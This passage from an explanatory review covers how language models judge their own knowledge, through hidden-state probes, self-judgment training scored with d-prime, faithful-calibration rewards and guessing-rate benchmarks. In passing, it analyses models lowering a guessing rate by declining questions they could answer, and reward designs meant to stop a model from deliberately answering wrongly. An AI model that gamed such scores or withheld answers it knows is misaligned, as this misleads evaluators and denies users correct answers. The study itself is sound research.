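|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, rare facts | 42 | 21% | 35% |
| Mistral-7B, common facts | 6 | 46% | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B, rare facts | 16 | 28% | 19% |
| Qwen3-8B, common facts | 5 | 56% | 6% |

When models got common facts wrong, the right answer often still ranked high among the alternatives. Training could in principle teach a model to lower its confidence when it has a strong alternative, but on rare facts there often wasn't one. These ranks may slightly overstate how well the models did, since the first token of a right answer can also begin many wrong ones.

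The models' hidden states also contained information about correctness that their confidence did not reflect. A classifier using these states separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.809 for the original Mistral-7B and 0.804 after ten passes of preference training. The training made the model's probabilities less trustworthy but hardly affected this signal. As with similar classifiers, part of the signal may reflect how hard the questions are.

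### Rewarding a correct "yes" or "no"

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, tried to train self-judgment without just making models say "no" more often. They ask a model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knows the answer. Their measure of discrimination comes from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

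The hit rate is how often the model says "yes" to questions it gets right, and the false-alarm rate is how often it says "yes" to questions it gets wrong. The function z converts each rate to a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model that says "yes" equally often in both cases has a d′ of 0, however often that is.

The choice of measure matters because the rate at which judgments match results can mislead. Gemini 3 Flash's judgments matched its results on 91% of questions, the highest rate among the commercial models tested. But it answered 93% of questions correctly and its judgment was "yes" on 96%, so the match rate would have been high even if its judgments were unrelated to whether its answers were correct. The hit and false-alarm rates below are calculated from Park and colleagues' other figures.

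| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |

To train smaller models, the researchers make many copies of a model with small random changes to the weights, score each copy, and shift the original's weights towards the changes that scored well. They use this method, an evolution strategy, because the score depends on two separate conversations. A copy gets 2 points for a right answer and a "yes", 0 for a wrong answer and a "yes", and 1 for any answer and a "no".

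If a model has a probability p of answering correctly, saying "yes" earns 2p points on average, while saying "no" always earns 1. The best policy is therefore to say "yes" when p is above 50%. Deliberately answering wrongly and then saying "no" gains nothing, because a right answer followed by "no" earns the same.

After training, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.93 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 0.29 to 1.02 for the 3B version and from 0.64 to 0.94 for the 7B version. Gemma 3 4B went from 0.04 to 0.92 and Llama 3.2 3B from 0.20 to 0.89. The models also got better at choosing whether to answer when a new prompt let them reply "I don't know". Qwen2.5-3B chose correctly on 78% of questions, up from 60%. The training had never used this prompt, so the models had learned more than how to answer one particular question about themselves.

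All the trained models ended up at a similar level despite very different starting points. The three Qwen models had AUROCs of about 0.75, and Fu and colleagues' trained model reached about 0.8. The available cues may not separate correct from incorrect trivia answers any better than this. The similarity could also come from the shared training method and questions.

Park and colleagues also tested whether the improvement depended on familiar names. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B half of the questions and answers in FictionalQA, a dataset about invented events, and then trained it to judge its own knowledge on ordinary trivia. The model's d′ on the invented events rose from 0.20 to 0.65, although it had never practised judging its knowledge of them. They conclude that the judgments refer to the model's internal state and do not depend on cue familiarity.

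The test rules out familiarity from the model's original training, but perhaps not from the experiment itself. The model answered about half of the questions correctly after learning half of them. If the questions it answered correctly were mostly the ones it had learned, a model that answered "yes" to any wording it had seen before would score well without checking whether it could recall the answer. A stricter test would be to teach the model many facts about an invented person and then ask for one it had never learned. The person's name would then be familiar, as Andrej Karpathy's was to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

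### Faithful confidence can still be wrong

A model's stated confidence can accurately reflect how consistently it gives an answer, even when that answer is wrong. For example, a model might name Sydney as the capital of Australia in nine of ten samples and report 90% confidence, although the capital is Canberra.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) call the match between stated and internal confidence faithful calibration. They estimate internal confidence from agreement among sampled answers. Factual calibration compares stated confidence with the share of answers that are correct. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is factually calibrated, but it is not faithfully calibrated if some of its answers are much more stable than others.

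Their method trains a model to attach a confidence rating to each sentence it writes, and then to estimate how faithful its own ratings were. A rating counts as faithful if it is close enough to the agreement among samples. The accuracy of the model's estimate is:

Z = 1 − (estimated share of faithful ratings − actual share)²

If eight of ten ratings are faithful and the model estimates six, Z is 1 − (0.6 − 0.8)² = 0.96. Among responses with above-average faithfulness, training multiplies the faithfulness part of the reward signal by 1 + Z, or 1.96. If the model had estimated that none of its ratings were faithful, Z would be 0.36 and the multiplier 1.36. Training therefore gives the most weight to responses whose ratings were faithful and whose faithfulness the model estimated accurately. Separate rewards for correct answers and factual calibration discourage the model from improving faithfulness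 by sacrificing either.

Liu and colleagues report improvements of up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning. The benefit carried over from the training questions to other sets without reducing accuracy. In a second step, another model turns the confidence ratings into phrases such as "probably", so the wording can be adapted to different readers without repeating the training.

Ratings that faithfully followed the agreement among a model's samples would be an improvement. Kumaran found that stated ratings partly reflect how likely a model is to stick with its answer, and Bartsch found that older models estimated their own consistency inaccurately. But samples can agree on a wrong answer. In *The Alignment Paradox*, about 68% of post-trained Mistral-7B's confident errors persisted under repeated sampling at a temperature of 0.7, and a perfectly faithful model would state high confidence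 in those errors.

Faithful training makes a language model fit the self-consistency model by design. It gives no reason to think that the language model can tell when a consistent answer is wrong, and only the rewards for factual correctness could teach it to do so.

### What a guessing rate shows

Results for the newest models mostly show how often they answer, not how confident they are. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), although only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate on the same test. In October, Artificial Analysis had reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

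The rate comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its denominator is all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined, so a model can lower its rate just by declining more. The table shows an invented model that would get 500 of 1,000 questions right if it answered all of them. Its discrimination has a d′ of 1 in every row, and only its willingness to answer changes.

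| Willingness to answer | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate | Output-bound accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 421 | 250 | 329 | 43% | 63% |
| Medium | 250 | 79 | 671 | 11% | 76% |
| Low | 79 | 11 | 910 | 1% | 88% |

The guessing rate falls from 43% to 1%, but the model gets no better at separating what it knows from what it doesn't, and it withholds most of its correct answers. Real models can also differ in how often they guess while being about equally good at making this distinction. In Park and colleagues' results, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same d′ but false-alarm rates of 77% and 53%.

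On a September 2026 leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest guessing rate, 1%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, and scored 43 on the test's main index, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones. Claude must therefore have answered about 24% of the questions wrong, which is roughly 73% of those it didn't answer correctly. Yet about three-quarters of the answers it gave were right. The two models also failed on different questions, and Claude's were probably harder, so their guessing rates don't measure the same task.

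Developers can train a model to be more or less willing to answer, and tests influence their choice. If a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, guessing can only help, which Artificial Analysis (2025) pointed out encourages laboratories to build models that attempt everything. When Artificial Analysis launched its AA-Omniscience test, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The test's index adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives no penalty for refusing, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 50%. According to Raschka, who writes about AI models, version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's broader Intelligence Index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to not guessing.

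A lower guessing rate is better evidence of discrimination when accuracy doesn't fall with it. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the rate dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy. If the newer model had simply declined more questions at random, it would have lost some correct answers. It may have become better at choosing which questions to decline, or it may have learned enough new facts to make up for the correct answers it withheld. The higher rate for GPT-6.2 Astra is hard to compare with either figure because Artificial Analysis had revised the test by then.

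Researchers could separate these explanations by asking each model the questions it declined again and requiring an answer. If the model got nearly all of them wrong, it was right to decline them. If it got as large a share right as on the questions it had chosen to answer, its low guessing rate came from reluctance alone. Including deceptive questions, which most models get wrong in the same way, would also show whether the model's caution extends to them.
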